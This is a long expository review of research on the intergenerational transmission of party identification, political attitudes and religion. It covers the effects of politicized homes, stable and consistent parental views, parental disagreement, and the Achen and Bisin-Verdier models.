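In this invented example, 26% of the children who matched their parents later changed, compared with 44% of those who did not match, counting both kinds of home together. This fits the result from Jennings and colleagues. But matching children from political homes changed more often than matching children from quiet homes, which fits Dinas's result. The example shows only that the two results are compatible.

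The studies also measure similarity differently: some use the slope relating children's partisanship to their parents', while Dinas's British results use the probability that parent and child support the same party. If every child from a political home moved one step toward the Republicans between 1965 and 1973, the slope would hardly change, because the children of Democrats and the children of Republicans would stay about as far apart as before. But many children would no longer give the same answer as their parents, so the probability of a match would fall. A political upbringing could therefore keep the children of Republicans more Republican than the children of Democrats while making both groups quicker to respond to events.

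Timing also explains some of the difference. The slopes of .44 and .64 describe high-school seniors, few of whom had been through the experiences that Dinas thinks would change them. The 1997 figures are harder to explain this way. Respondents that year averaged 23, so many had reached the ages at which children of political parents are supposed to leave their parents' party. If the older respondents had already done so in large numbers, a slope of .73 in the most political homes is surprisingly high, unless the younger ones account for nearly all of it.

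Even for 1965 alone, different methods have given different answers. When Jennings and Niemi examined these families in 1966, they rejected their own hypothesis that politics in the home mattered. A difference of .20 between the two ends of an index is easy to miss if researchers sort families into a few groups. With four evenly spaced levels of politicization, neighboring groups would differ by only about .07. Random errors in the answers about family discussion would put some families into the wrong group and shrink the difference further. Such errors have less effect on an index based on several answers, which may be why the later analysis found an effect that the first did not.

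### Belgian teenagers and Swedish politicians

Parents and children are less likely to agree by chance when there are more parties to choose from, so a multiparty country provides a harder test of transmission than a two-party one. In *The Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Intentions in a Multiparty Setting*, Hooghe and Boonen (2014) used the survey of Flemish families that Boonen and colleagues also analyzed. In 2012, 3,426 pupils aged 14 and 15 said which of eight parties they would vote for, or named another, and each parent received a separate questionnaire. Of the pupils, 42.9% chose the same party as their mother, 38.0% the same as their father, and 53.3% the same as at least one of them. About 19% of randomly matched parent-child pairs would agree if parents' choices were spread across the parties as their children's were.

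Hooghe and Boonen measured politicization by asking each parent how often they discussed politics with the other parent and within the family. The measure captured what the four answers had in common and, because the parents answered, did not depend on the teenager's memory. Pupils from more politicized families were more likely to agree on a party with their mother and with their father. By a rough conversion of the published coefficients, pupils whose families were one standard deviation above average in politicization would be about five percentage points more likely to agree with either parent (43% instead of 38% for fathers). The result did not depend on the size of the party, which matters because any two people are more likely to agree by chance on a popular party than on a small one.

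The pupils also reported how often they talked about politics with each parent. Those who talked more with their father were more likely to agree with him, while the estimate for mothers was smaller and just short of statistical significance. Hooghe and Boonen suspect that fathers talk more about parties and elections, since pupils who discussed politics with their father had a better idea of how he would vote, but those who discussed it with their mother did not know her vote any better. However, the estimates for the two parents (.141 and .091) are so close, given their margins of error, that the difference could easily be due to chance.

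The Belgian study thus finds an effect of talk, at least for fathers, whether parents or children do the reporting. It does not adjust for the pupil's own interest in politics, and an interested teenager may prompt the whole family to talk about it more. Hooghe and Boonen caution that their data can't demonstrate causal influence. They are less cautious when they infer from the high level of agreement that generational replacement is no longer a main source of political change. Their pupils were 15 and lived at home, and Dinas argues that agreement at that age lasts better in some families than in others.

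*Intergenerational Transmission of Party Affiliation Within Political Families* (Aggeborn and Nyman, 2020) covers adults from some of the most political homes in Sweden. It uses population registers to link everyone who stood for local, regional or national office between 1982 and 2014 to parents, siblings and grandparents who had also stood. Of 14,275 candidates whose mother or father had run before them, 76% ran for the parent's party. This figure leaves out candidates whose parents had run for different parties. If each parent were paired with a random candidate from the election in which the child stood, the expected figure would be 19%. Candidates ran for the same party as their siblings in 61% of cases and their grandparents in 35%.

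Most of these candidates had stayed with their parents' party, although they were adults, deeply involved in politics and free to choose among eight parties in parliament. This seems to count against Dinas's conclusion, but the data include only people who ran for office. A daughter who rejects her father's party may stay out of politics to avoid a quarrel. Parents can also help their children win a nomination in a party where the parents have friends. If only half of politicians' children kept the family party, but those who kept it were three times as likely to run for office, three quarters of the candidates would be running for the parent's party, which is about what Aggeborn and Nyman found.

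The registers also show where the children grew up. Candidates who had lived with the politician parent throughout childhood ran for the same party in an estimated 77% of cases, compared with an estimated 31% for those who never had. Aggeborn and Nyman counted a child as living with a parent if both were registered in the same county, because many children of separated parents spend time in both homes. When they used much smaller areas, the difference shrank but did not disappear. Parents and children with similar incomes at age 33 were no more likely to share a party than those with different incomes, which counts against the idea that families vote alike because they share economic interests.

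Aggeborn and Nyman read this as support for the view that children learn their politics through conversations at home. An absent father can't easily have those conversations, but he also doesn't choose the neighborhood or take his children to party meetings, and he may be on bad terms with them. Every family in the study also includes a politician, so there are no homes without political talk to compare them with.

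### When politics is everywhere

The effect of family talk may also depend on how much politics children hear elsewhere. Tyler and Iyengar compared how much American adolescents in 1980 and 2019 trusted the party they opposed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average fell from 3.14, or about half of the time, to 2.01, or "not very often". In 2019, 11-year-olds were already as polarized as 17-year-olds. That year, adolescents who shared their parent's party also favored their own party over the other more strongly than adolescents who did not. In 1980, the two groups had hardly differed.

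Tyler and Iyengar consider parental influence the most likely explanation, but their comparison includes no measure of how much families talked. They acknowledge that neighborhoods where nearly everyone supports one party could produce the same pattern, and that the controversies of the Trump presidency may have led children to talk more with their friends. Amid such controversy, a child whose family rarely discusses politics may still learn which side the family supports from television, a phone or a remark about the president. Parents and children would then resemble each other more than they used to, but household politicization would make less difference than it did in 1997. This is a guess, but it would help explain why a survey of 10-to-12-year-olds in 2024–25 found no link with parents' political interest.

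How well families communicate may matter more than how often they talk. *Listen to Me*, a study of 1,048 pairs of American parents and middle-school children, measured how accurately each perceived the other's political views. Pairs who perceived each other accurately agreed more in their views and in their feelings about politics. The study treats mutual accuracy as a sign of good communication, but projection could produce the same result. If a parent and child each assume the other shares their views, both will be accurate whenever they happen to agree. Measuring the conversations directly would give more convincing evidence.

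### Religious homes

Among Americans raised in a religion, those who grew up in the most religious homes are the most likely to still identify with it as adults. Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) surveyed 8,937 American adults about their upbringing in May 2025 for the Pew Research Center report *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* They scored four answers from 0 to 2 and added them to make a scale from 0 to 8: how often the respondent went to services as a child, how often the parents talked with them about religion, how many of five activities (such as saying grace or reading religious stories) they did regularly, and how religious they considered the household.

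| Religiousness of childhood home | Score | Share of all adults | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7–8 | 26% | 82% |
| Medium-high | 5–6 | 25% | 77% |
| Medium-low | 2–4 | 31% | 62% |
| Low | 0–1 | 18% | 47% |

Talk is only a quarter of this scale, but the published figures allow a rough comparison with the rest. Among people raised Protestant, 34% of those who are still Protestant recall their parents talking about religion very or extremely often, compared with 20% of those who now have no religion. The figures are 83% and 66% for attending services at least monthly, and 49% and 27% for regularly doing four or five of the religious activities. The odds ratios are about 2.1 for talk, 2.5 for attendance and 2.6 for the activities. Practice has a slightly stronger link with staying Protestant than talk does, but families that pray together probably also talk about religion, and these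 comparisons don't separate the two.

Quiet parents may have passed on their beliefs despite the low retention at the bottom of the table. If a woman's parents called themselves Methodists but never went to church or mentioned God, and she now describes her religion as "nothing in particular", she counts as having left, though she may believe and practice almost exactly as they did. Some of the difference between 82% and 47% therefore reflects how much religion the parents had to pass on. To find out how closely these children follow their parents, researchers would have to ask the parents too.

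The survey also relies on memory, in some cases of a childhood half a century earlier. A man who still goes to church every Sunday may remember more bedtime prayers than his brother who stopped going at 16, which would exaggerate the link between a religious home and retention. The survey would understate the link if people who left in anger remember their home as more religious than it was. Alper and colleagues raise a similar problem about whether people remember their early experiences of religion as good or bad, since leaving a religion may make those experiences seem worse in hindsight.

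If the memories are roughly right, religion does not follow the pattern that Dinas found for party. Of Americans who change religion, 85% do so by age 30, so most of the adults in the survey had already passed through the years in which he expects children of political homes to break away. Yet those from the most religious homes were the most likely to have stayed in their childhood religion. Perhaps this is because young people who love politics spend much of their time hearing the other side's arguments, while those who love their church spend much of theirs with people who share their faith, and may well marry one of them.

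## Are steady, strong and prominent views passed on more often?

Among the Michigan families of 1965, Jennings and colleagues found that children followed their parents much more closely on race and school prayer when the parent's own opinion stayed the same over the years. Living in a political home did not bring parents and children closer on either subject.

Researchers often say that parents with steady, strong views send "clear" cues, but the word can refer to four properties: parental stability, value strength, consistency across issues and salience. Parental stability is how little a parent's view changes over time. A father who tells interviewers in 1965, 1973 and 1982 that he is slightly against school prayer has a stable view, but he scores low on value strength because he is close to the neutral midpoint. A mother who is passionately in favor in one interview and passionately against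 in the next has strong but unstable views. Parents who give the liberal answer on guns, taxes and abortion are consistent across issues, even if they feel mildly about each one. Salience is how prominent an issue is in public debate or in the home.

The four tend to occur together, since people who care deeply about a prominent issue seldom change their minds about it. A study that measures only one may therefore detect the effect of another.

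### Parents who keep their views

In the 1965 pairs, the slope for racial attitudes was .07 where the parent's answers were unstable over the years and .42 where they were stable. For school prayer, the slopes were -.05 and .44. Knowing an unstable parent's answer was therefore almost no help in guessing the child's. By comparison, politicization raised the slope for party by .20 in the same year.

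These differences are large, but the timing of the interviews makes them hard to interpret. The interviewers first met the parents in 1965, when the children were about to leave home, so they could observe only later changes of mind. A father who opposed school integration throughout his daughter's childhood but accepted it in 1970 counts as unstable. Mistakes of this kind would make stability look less important than it is. But a daughter who disagreed with her father in 1965 may also have changed his mind by 1973. In that case, her disagreement caused his instability, rather than the reverse. Researchers could avoid this problem with the 1997 pairs, because those parents had already answered in 1973 and 1982, before most of their children were old enough to argue with them.

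Unreliable answers could produce the same pattern even if all homes were alike. Random error in the parents' answers shrinks a slope according to a simple rule:

Observed slope = true slope × reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in parents' answers that reflects real differences of opinion. Suppose the true slope for racial attitudes is .44 in every home, and reliability is .95 among stable parents and .16 among unstable parents. The survey will then show slopes of .42 and .07, respectively. Sorting parents by how much their answers change inevitably puts the unreliable answers in one group.

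This objection is less serious than it seems, because parents who answer almost at random probably have no settled opinion for their children to copy. In these families, the lack of a settled opinion explains both the noisy answers and the weak cues. Noisy answers and weak cues are competing explanations only for parents who hold a firm opinion but misread the question.

Outside the Michigan study, the evidence on stability is thinner. The Survey Center on American Life (2024) found that 62% of Americans whose parents consistently voted Democratic are Democrats today, and 57% of those with consistently Republican parents are Republicans. Both groups were far more likely than other Americans to share their parents' politics. However, these people were recalling their parents' votes and may have projected their own politics onto them. Parents who always voted for one party had also usually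 agreed with each other, which could explain some of the result.

By contrast, *The Intergenerational Transmission of Gender-Role Attitudes and Behavior*, a University of Maryland dissertation, found that how daughters later divided housework with their partners depended more on when in childhood they were exposed to their mothers' attitudes than on whether those attitudes stayed the same. This is a weak test because the division of housework also depends on the partner, but it raises the possibility that a mother who changes her mind early influences her daughter as much as one who never does.

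### Strong views and consistent views

Hatemi and Ojeda found that children were more willing to adopt the party they attributed to a parent if that parent had strong views. Comparing 1980 and 2019, Tyler and Iyengar found that adolescents who shared their parent's party voiced more polarized views if the parent was more polarized. This second finding concerns how strongly children feel about the parties when they already share their parent's party, and it doesn't show that more polarized parents are more likely to pass their party on.

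Political scientists call people ideologically constrained if they give consistently liberal or consistently conservative answers. Clinton Jenkins tested whether such parents pass on more of their attitudes in *On ideological consistency and the intergenerational transmission of political attitudes* (2026). According to *Passing political views to the next generation* (2026), a summary from ICPSR, the archive that distributes the Michigan data, Jenkins matched the original parents with their children using the 1973 interviews, and those children with their own offspring using the 1997 wave. Parents with highly consistent views were significantly more likely to pass on their political attitudes than parents with mixed views. A significant difference may still be small. The students of 1965 were about 26 in 1973, so the result does not depend on teenagers who still lived at home.

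Jenkins made the argument earlier in a dissertation, *A Tale of Two Families* (Jenkins, 2018), which also used a new survey of parents and adolescents in Indianapolis and Charleston. The dissertation reports the same pattern across several datasets and periods. Parents who followed the news more closely were also better at passing on their views about particular issues, even after Jenkins accounted for other explanations. Over the past few decades, politically engaged parents have become more successful at transmission and unengaged parents less so, a split that also appears in the Michigan slopes for party. Jenkins suggests that polarization and the wider choice of media may help explain this change.

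Consistency is hard to separate from strength. On a scale that averages ten questions, a parent who gives ten liberal answers scores at the liberal end, while a parent who gives five liberal and five conservative answers scores in the middle, however strongly he or she holds each opinion. Consistency could still plausibly matter in its own right. A son who has never heard his mother mention gun laws can guess her view if she is liberal on everything else, but if her opinions are mixed, he has to hear each one.

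### Issues that everyone is arguing about

Parents and children agree more on some issues because the whole country is talking about them. In 1965, the year of the Selma marches and the Voting Rights Act, school integration ranked second only to party in Jennings and Niemi's table. Jennings and colleagues later found that agreement on race, and on business versus labor, rose and fell with public attention to those issues between 1965 and 1997. Abortion was barely a national issue in 1965. By 1997 it had divided Americans for more than two decades, and the slope between parents and children reached .70, close to the figure for party in the most political homes.

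The prominence of racial issues may also help explain why political homes had no advantage in passing on views about race in 1965. When an issue is on the news every evening, even parents who dislike politics will react to it in front of their children, so less political homes provide nearly as many cues as political ones. The data don't show whether this mattered more than what children in political homes heard from outside the family.

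One weakness of comparing issues is that they differ in many ways besides prominence. People rarely change their minds about abortion, and many hear about it at church, so the slope of .70 could owe as much to parents' stable views and shared religion as to public debate. A better test would follow one issue as its prominence rises and falls. The Michigan study did this with race, but with only two surveys, 32 years apart.

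### Ten-year-olds and the 2024 election

If salience matters, young children should resemble their parents most on the subjects they can't avoid hearing about. In *The Emerging Structure of Political Preferences in Childhood*, Keskintürk, Johnston and Vaisey (2026) surveyed 228 children aged 10 to 12 and 173 parents in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. The survey began in October 2024, in the last weeks of the presidential campaign, and ended in August 2025. Each child answered alone on a video call while a researcher watched to make sure nobody helped. The questions were worded as in adult surveys, and the researchers told the children that "don't know" was an acceptable answer.

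Parents and children agreed most about Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and the two parties. They also agreed fairly closely on abortion, immigration and guns. On most of the other policy questions, which included health care, jobs and the environment, the rank correlation was below about .25.

Children were also more likely to have opinions about people than about policies. Only 8% had no opinion of Trump, while 48% had none on the government's role in reducing inequality. More children lacked an opinion on immigration than lacked a party, but those who had an opinion on immigration tended to share their parent's. The correlations leave out children who answered "don't know", so parents and children can appear to agree closely on an issue because the few children who have heard of it learned about it at home.

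The low correlations are also imprecise. There were at most 196 parent-child pairs, and the calculation for inequality left out roughly half of the children. With 100 pairs, a correlation of .25 has a confidence interval of about .06 to .43. The families were richer and better educated than average, and 77% of the parents who answered were women. Keskintürk and colleagues think the sample probably makes children look more opinionated, and their opinions more organized, than is true of American children in general.

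Parents' political interest made no difference to how closely their children agreed with them, and parents' political knowledge made only a modest difference. Parents with more extreme opinions did have children with more extreme opinions, and the parents' extremity predicted a child's extremity better than the child's own characteristics did. But extremity here means distance from the midpoint in either direction, so a daughter who loathes Trump as much as her father admires him fits the pattern. The finding therefore isn't evidence that extreme parents are better at passing on their own views.

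Children's policy opinions were correlated along the same left-right dimension as adults' opinions, but more weakly. The average correlation between two answers was .24 for children and .47 for parents. Children's opinions of the candidates and parties were the most closely related to their overall position. Keskintürk and colleagues suggest that children's feelings about prominent politicians may form early and shape their other opinions.

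That would give consistent parents an advantage that has nothing to do with how they talk about policy. Suppose a girl learns at ten that her parents are Democrats and, over the next decade, picks up the party's positions from the news, without her parents ever mentioning an issue. She ends up agreeing with them on everything if they hold all of those positions, but if they oppose abortion, she ends up disagreeing with them about that.

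### Imitation or a forecast?

Bandura's theory can explain most of these findings, since children get more frequent and noticeable cues when a parent's views are stable and when an issue is prominent. A parent whose views change gives the child several models to copy, and the child may remember any of them.

Achen (2002), in *Parental Socialization and Rational Party Identification*, reached a similar prediction by treating the teenager as a sensible decision-maker. Teenagers ignore their parents' advice about haircuts, so why would they accept it about parties? Achen's answer is that parents' experience is a poor guide to which haircuts will be in fashion but a fairly good guide to which party will serve the child. In the model, each party brings each voter benefits that vary from year to year around a steady average. That average depends on the voter's place in society, such as income and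 religion, and children tend to end up in places similar to their parents'. A new voter with no experience of her own should therefore start from her parents' experience and discount it:

Child's starting view = ρ × λ × parent's average experience

Rho (ρ) is the correlation between what the parties do for parents and what they will do for their children. Lambda (λ) is the reliability of the parent's experience, and equals 1/(1 + error variance). It is close to 1 if the parties treated the parent much the same every year, and close to 0 if their treatment was erratic.

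Imagine two mothers who have both, on average, done one unit better under the Democrats, and let ρ be .6. One has a steady record with an error variance of .25, while the other has an erratic record with an error variance of 4. Their daughters should start here:

Steady record: .6 × 1/(1 + .25) × 1 = .48

Erratic record: .6 × 1/(1 + 4) × 1 = .12

The less noisy signal gets four times the weight. The daughter of the mother with the erratic record also starts out less certain, so new events will change her views more easily. Achen applies the same reasoning to whole countries. After the Second World War, young people in Germany, France and Italy had weak party loyalties, which makes sense if dictatorship and changes of regime had made their parents' experience a poor guide.

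Achen's model does not quite predict the Michigan slopes, so they are not clear confirmation of it. In the model's equations, the mother with the erratic record discounts that record, as her daughter does, and places herself at .2, while the mother with the steady record places herself at .8. Each daughter then stands at .6 of her mother's position, so a survey without errors would find the same slope in both kinds of home. Ordinary survey errors bring back some difference, because they blur a small leaning more than a large one. If those errors have a variance of .2, the slope is .48 for the steady record and .30 for the erratic one. Achen knew of no direct test of the prediction about households, only rough ones, such as an old finding that people raised in less politically active homes have party loyalties closer to the center.

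The model also suits parties better than moral questions. A party can raise or lower a voter's taxes, but it is hard to say what future benefit a teenager would be forecasting when she forms a view on school prayer, where stability made the largest difference.

Imitation and forecasting lead to different expectations about children whose lives turn out unlike their parents'. A plumber's son who is becoming a surgeon has good reason to discount his father's experience of the parties, however steady it was, if he is forecasting which party will suit him, but his prospects are irrelevant if he simply copies what he saw at home. Achen wrote in 2002 that nobody seemed to have investigated whether social mobility weakens inherited party loyalty. Aggeborn and Nyman's study of Swedish politicians provides a partial answer, since politicians whose incomes resembled their parents' were no more likely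 to share their parents' party. This favors imitation somewhat, although politicians' families are unusual and income is only one part of social position.

### Families far from the average view

Strong opinions can be common. Nearly everyone strongly disapproves of theft, for example, so a family with no opinion about it would be more unusual than one that strongly disapproves. Some researchers have therefore measured how much a family's values differ from the values of the surrounding society, which they call the zeitgeist.

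The zeitgeist, like a shared neighborhood or church, can make parents' and children's values similar even if parents pass nothing on. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, a review article, describes an early attempt by Klaus Boehnke to measure the influence of surroundings. Boehnke randomly matched each child with a father, a mother and another child from other families. The combined values of these three strangers were as closely linked to the child's values as the mother's were, and more closely than the father's. More recently, Li and colleagues studied 1,055 parent-child pairs. According to a summary on the medical education site Omnicuris, they found that family had a strong influence and that the wider society also played a significant role as children entered adulthood.

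Boehnke, Hadjar and Baier (2007), in *Parent-Child Value Similarity*, found that parents and children were more alike in families whose values were far from society's average. Achen's formula does not predict this, because it discounts a parent's view by the same proportion whether that view is common or rare. Imitation explains the finding better, since people notice distinctive behavior. A child whose parents are the only pacifists on the street knows what they believe and that they believe it deliberately, whereas a child of typical parents may not realize that the parents hold a view at all. Part of the difference could be statistical, however. Parents near the average give similar answers, and when answers barely vary, random error hides most of the link between parent and child.

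Families with unusual values may also arrange their children's lives to protect those values. *Value Transmission and Zeitgeist Revisited* (2008), a chapter in a book edited by the psychologist Ute Schönpflug, reports that Knafo's 2003 study in Israel found stronger transmission where parents shared the values of the child's school. This is compatible with the finding about unusual families, because a devout family in a mostly secular country can be far from the national average and still agree completely with the religious school it has chosen. The child then hears the same unusual message from parents, teachers and classmates, but in a survey of only parent and child, all of that influence appears to come from the home.

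## What happens when the parents disagree?

A girl with a Democratic mother and a Republican father will differ from at least one parent whatever she decides, which counts as a partial failure of transmission in a survey. This makes it hard to measure the effect of parental agreement, the extent to which the two parents hold the same view, party or faith. Some of the gap in transmission between homes where parents agree and homes where they disagree is real, but some of it results from this way of counting.

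According to Iyengar, Konitzer and Tedin's *The Home as a Political Fortress*, by 1974 Jennings and Niemi considered agreement between parents the most important single influence on whether children share their parents' politics. The 1988 Health and Lifestyles Study seems to support this. Ojeda and Hatemi compared 2,228 cases in which the parents were both Republicans, both Democrats or both independents with 942 in which they differed.

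| Correlation between | Mothers, parents agree | Fathers, parents agree | Mothers, parents disagree | Fathers, parents disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's party and child's party | .48 | .48 | .21 | .09 |
| Parent's party and child's belief about it | .76 | .77 | .47 | .38 |
| Child's belief and child's party | .58 | .55 | .41 | .36 |

In homes where the parents disagreed, the father's party barely predicted the child's, and the mother's predicted it only weakly. Jennings and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2009 from two sets of mother-father-child triads, 430 from the families of 1965 and 539 from the next generation. A parent's apparent influence was weaker when the other parent held an opposing view.

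### Two parents pulling in different directions

A correlation between mother and child also picks up the father's influence. If the parents agree, his influence pushes the child toward the mother's position and makes her look more persuasive than she is. If they disagree, it pushes the child away from her. Suppose that both parents have the same influence, b, in every home, and that all views are in standard units:

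Child = b × Mother + b × Father + everything else

The correlation between mother and child is then

b + b × r

where r is the correlation between the two parents. Let b be .24. Among couples with identical views, r is 1, and the mother-child correlation is .24 + .24, or .48. Among disagreeing couples, r is negative. If a quarter of them pair a Democrat with a Republican and the rest pair a partisan with an independent, r is about -.4, and the correlation falls to .24 - .10, or .14. The two real figures for disagreeing parents, .21 and .09, average .15.

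So a drop as large as the one in the first row could appear even if disagreement did nothing to either parent's influence. The example uses an invented mix of couples and assumes that views are equally spread out in both kinds of home, so it doesn't show that arithmetic explains the whole drop. But it does show that the correlations can't establish a loss of influence. The same caution applies to any slope fitted for one parent at a time. For a fairer test, a researcher can put both parents into one equation and check whether each parent's own coefficient shrinks when the other disagrees.

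The second row of the table is harder to explain away, because a child could know how each parent votes even when they vote differently. Yet children of disagreeing parents were worse at identifying how each parent votes. Ojeda and Hatemi suggest that agreeing parents give the child consistent information, and that disagreeing parents may avoid politics because it causes tension. A child may also assume that a married couple votes the same way, and guess the mother's party partly from the father's. If a child's belief about the mother's party depended on her real party with a weight of .55 and on the father's with a weight of .21, the correlation between that belief and her real party would be .76 in agreeing homes and about .47 in the homes of the invented example.

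A parent who wants to be understood would need a different remedy under each explanation. Talking more would help if the couple is saying less to keep the peace, but if the child is confusing one parent's views with the other's, it would help only if the parents made clear that they disagree.

### Siding with one parent or with neither

Counting where the children end up avoids some of the problems with correlations, though it can also mislead. Iyengar and colleagues counted the children who shared neither parent's party in the 430 triads of 1965. They then did the same with American voter files from 2014 and 2016, using address, age and similar details to infer which voters belonged to the same family.

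| Children who match neither parent | Parents agree | Parents disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 interviews | 23.5% | 24.7% |
| Voter files, 2014 and 2016 | 10.5% | 25.4% |
| Choosing at random among three equally popular options | 67% | 33% |

Iyengar and colleagues conclude from the top row that whether the parents agreed made no difference in 1965. That conflicts with what Jennings and colleagues found in triads from the same study, and the bottom row may explain why. Parents who disagree hold two of the three positions (Democrat, Republican and independent), so a child is likely to match one of them by chance. A miss rate of about 24% is therefore far below chance when the parents agree but only a little below it when they disagree.

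We can estimate the size of the difference by assuming that some children copy a parent and the rest choose at random. The miss rate is then the share who don't copy, multiplied by the chance of a random miss. For 1965, this gives 65% copying in homes where the parents agreed and 26% where they disagreed. For the voter files, it gives 84% and 24%. By this measure, disagreement mattered in 1965 too. Children of agreeing parents now follow them more closely than they did then, while the rate for children of disagreeing parents has changed little.

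The 26% is probably too low, because a son whose parents influence him equally toward opposite parties may become an independent, and he is then counted as uninfluenced by either. The 65% may be too high, because couples who agree often live among people who share their views. But these errors would have to be large to explain the whole gap.

In the voter files, parents who agreed passed on their party in 85.6% of cases, and parents who disagreed did so in 39.4%. Much of this gap is unavoidable, because a child whose parents belong to different parties can match only one of them, so the parents' average success rate can't exceed 50%.

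### What children of mixed-faith homes become

Parents disagree about religion in a larger number of homes. About one in five American adults grew up with two people of different religions, or with one religious and one nonreligious person, according to Pew Research Center's *One-in-Five U.S. Adults Were Raised in Interfaith Homes* (2016). The share is 13% among people born before 1946 and 27% among those born from 1981 to 1996. The figures come mainly from a 2015 survey in which 5,000 adults described who had raised them.

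Of adults whose parents had different religious identities, 48% now share their mother's, 28% share their father's and 24% share neither. The next table shows how often parents passed on the religion in each row, depending on the other parent's religious identity.

| Religion of one parent | Other parent Protestant | Other parent Catholic | Other parent unaffiliated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant | 80% | 38% | 56% |
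| Catholic | 29% | 62% | 32% |
| None | 34% | 42% | 63% |

Catholics with a Catholic spouse were about twice as likely to have a child who stayed Catholic as those with a Protestant or unaffiliated spouse. Having an unaffiliated spouse made less difference to whether Protestants' children stayed Protestant, but many of those children moved to a different Protestant denomination. Of people with one Protestant and one unaffiliated parent, only 24% belong to the Protestant parent's denominational family, such as Baptist.

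Some evidence suggests that children in mixed homes are also more likely to leave religion altogether. Of people with a Protestant and a Catholic parent, 26% now have no religion, compared with 14% of those raised only Protestant and 20% of those raised only Catholic. These figures count only religious affiliation, so they can't show whether children who chose one parent's religion are less committed to it.

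A mixed home could be less effective because the child lacks a second parent to reinforce the first, or because the other parent sets a competing example. Data on people raised by a single parent help separate these effects, since those people had neither reinforcement nor competition. Pew Research Center found that 58% of people raised by a single Catholic parent are Catholic today, compared with 62% of those raised by two Catholic parents. For Protestants, the figures are 75% and 80%. Lacking a second believer therefore seems to have little effect, much less than having a parent who believes something else.

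But people who marry outside their faith also tend to be less devout. Among religious Americans whose spouse shared their faith, 77% were highly observant, compared with 54% of those whose spouse had another religion and 51% of those whose spouse had none. The first group was also more likely to discuss religion with their spouse a lot (36%, compared with 20% and 11%). Pew Research Center notes that it can't tell from its data whether mixed marriage makes people less observant or less observant people are more likely to enter one.

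Weak commitment alone can produce retention nearly as low as that of mixed homes. Among people with an entirely Catholic upbringing, 73% are still Catholic if religion was very important to their family, but only 38% are if it was not too important or not at all important, compared with 29% and 32% for mixed homes. Much of the apparent effect of disagreement may therefore come from growing up in a home where religion mattered little. Separating the two effects would require comparing mixed and matched homes in which the Catholic parents were equally devout.

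Parents in these studies who differ on religion also rarely argue about it. Nearly three quarters of people from mixed homes said their parents had disagreed about religion not much or not at all. Some couples may have settled the matter early, and others may have left it unsettled without noticing. Pew Research Center asked parents in marriages between a religious and an unaffiliated spouse how they were raising their children. Only 16% of the religious spouses said "with no religion", compared with nearly four in ten of the unaffiliated spouses. If parents don't agree on what they are teaching a child, the child's recollection decades later will not be a precise record of it.

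### One churchgoing parent or two

Voas and Crockett (2005), in *Religion in Britain*, studied practice and belief as well as labels, using the British Household Panel Survey, which Dinas also used, and a series of attitude surveys. They found that parents pass on only about half of their religiosity to their children but almost always pass on a lack of religion. WWRN's *Study refutes faith in silent majority*, a news report on the research, describes 14 years of data from 10,500 households. When both parents went to church at least once a month, about 48% of the children became churchgoers, compared with about half that share when only one parent did.

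Disagreement would nearly halve the chance of raising a churchgoing child even if each parent had a separate chance of success. If each churchgoing parent had a 24% chance, two such parents would both fail in .76 × .76, or 58%, of homes and at least one would succeed in the other 42%. The actual rate for two churchgoing parents is 48%, which leaves only a small bonus for acting together.

Voas and Storm (2012), in *The intergenerational transmission of churchgoing in England and Australia*, used a 2001 survey of church congregations in the two countries that covered three generations. They also found that two churchgoing parents have a considerably stronger effect than one. Couples tended to go to church together, and Voas and Storm think that husbands and wives decide jointly and encourage each other. A mother who goes alone may therefore also differ from one who goes with her husband in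 how often she attends. Grandparents' churchgoing mattered as well, and a substantial part of their influence appeared to reach the grandchildren directly rather than through the parents.

In British homes with one religious parent, the nonreligious parent usually has the advantage, because a lack of religion is much easier to pass on. The two sides are more even in the United States. Of Americans with two unaffiliated parents, 63% had no religion in 2015, about the same as the share of children of two Catholics who stayed Catholic. The balance may be shifting, since Alper and colleagues found that 73% of all Americans raised without a religion still had none in 2023–24.

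### The Bisin-Verdier model

Two economists, Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier, turned the difference between matched and mixed homes into a formal model in *Beyond the Melting Pot* (2000). The model treats a faith or an ethnic identity as a trait that a child either has or lacks. In a home where both parents hold the trait, they succeed in passing it on directly with probability t. If they fail, the child copies someone met at random in the wider society, who holds the trait with probability q, its share of the population. The child of two parents with the trait therefore acquires it with probability

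t + (1 - t)q

With t = .6 and q = .3, this is .6 + .4 × .3, or .72. In the simplest version of the model, a mixed couple never passes on a trait directly, because the parents don't share an aim. Their child instead copies a stranger and acquires the trait with probability .3.

The parents in a matched home choose t, and raising it takes time and effort. They make the effort because they judge the child's future by their own values and want the child to share them. The effect depends on the surrounding society. Raising t from .6 to .7 adds .07 to the child's chance of acquiring the trait when q is .3, but only .01 when q is .9, since a child in a society that is nine-tenths Catholic will probably turn out Catholic anyway. The model implies that minorities work harder at transmission than majorities. This would be another reason why, as Boehnke and colleagues found, parents and children are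 more alike in families whose values are unusual.

The same reasoning applies to choosing a spouse. When t is .6, marrying someone who shares the trait raises the child's chance of having it from .30 to .72 for minority parents and from .90 to .96 for majority parents. People in small groups therefore have more to gain from finding a partner within the group, for example through a church or a religious school, and under the model's assumptions they search harder.

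Several of these assumptions are too simple. In the model, a child can't end up half committed or adopt a blend of the parents' faiths. In practice, parents in mixed couples may try hard to pass on their faiths, and one may give way to the other. The influence of churchgoing grandparents shows that children do not copy people drawn at random from the whole country.

If mixed couples have no direct success in passing on either parent's affiliation, their children should be divided in roughly the same proportions as the population. In 2014, about 47% of American adults were Protestant, 21% were Catholic and 23% had no religion. Children of a Protestant and a Catholic come fairly close, at 38%, 29% and 26%. But among children of a Catholic and an unaffiliated parent, only 20% are Protestant, while 32% are Catholic and 42% have no religion, so their parents, or at least the people around their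 parents, clearly made a difference. Assuming no direct success is therefore a convenient approximation for some mixed couples and wrong for others.

Bisin, Giorgio Topa and Verdier tested the model in *Religious Intermarriage and Socialization in the United States* (2004). They used the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, to estimate how strong parents' preference for children of their own faith must be to explain the observed rates of intermarriage and transmission. The rates fitted a model in which Protestants, Catholics and Jews all strongly preferred children who shared their religion and made sacrifices to bring this about. Their estimates implied a very different future religious mix for the country than a straight-line projection of the intermarriage rates at the time would, because parents in the model respond as their group grows or shrinks.

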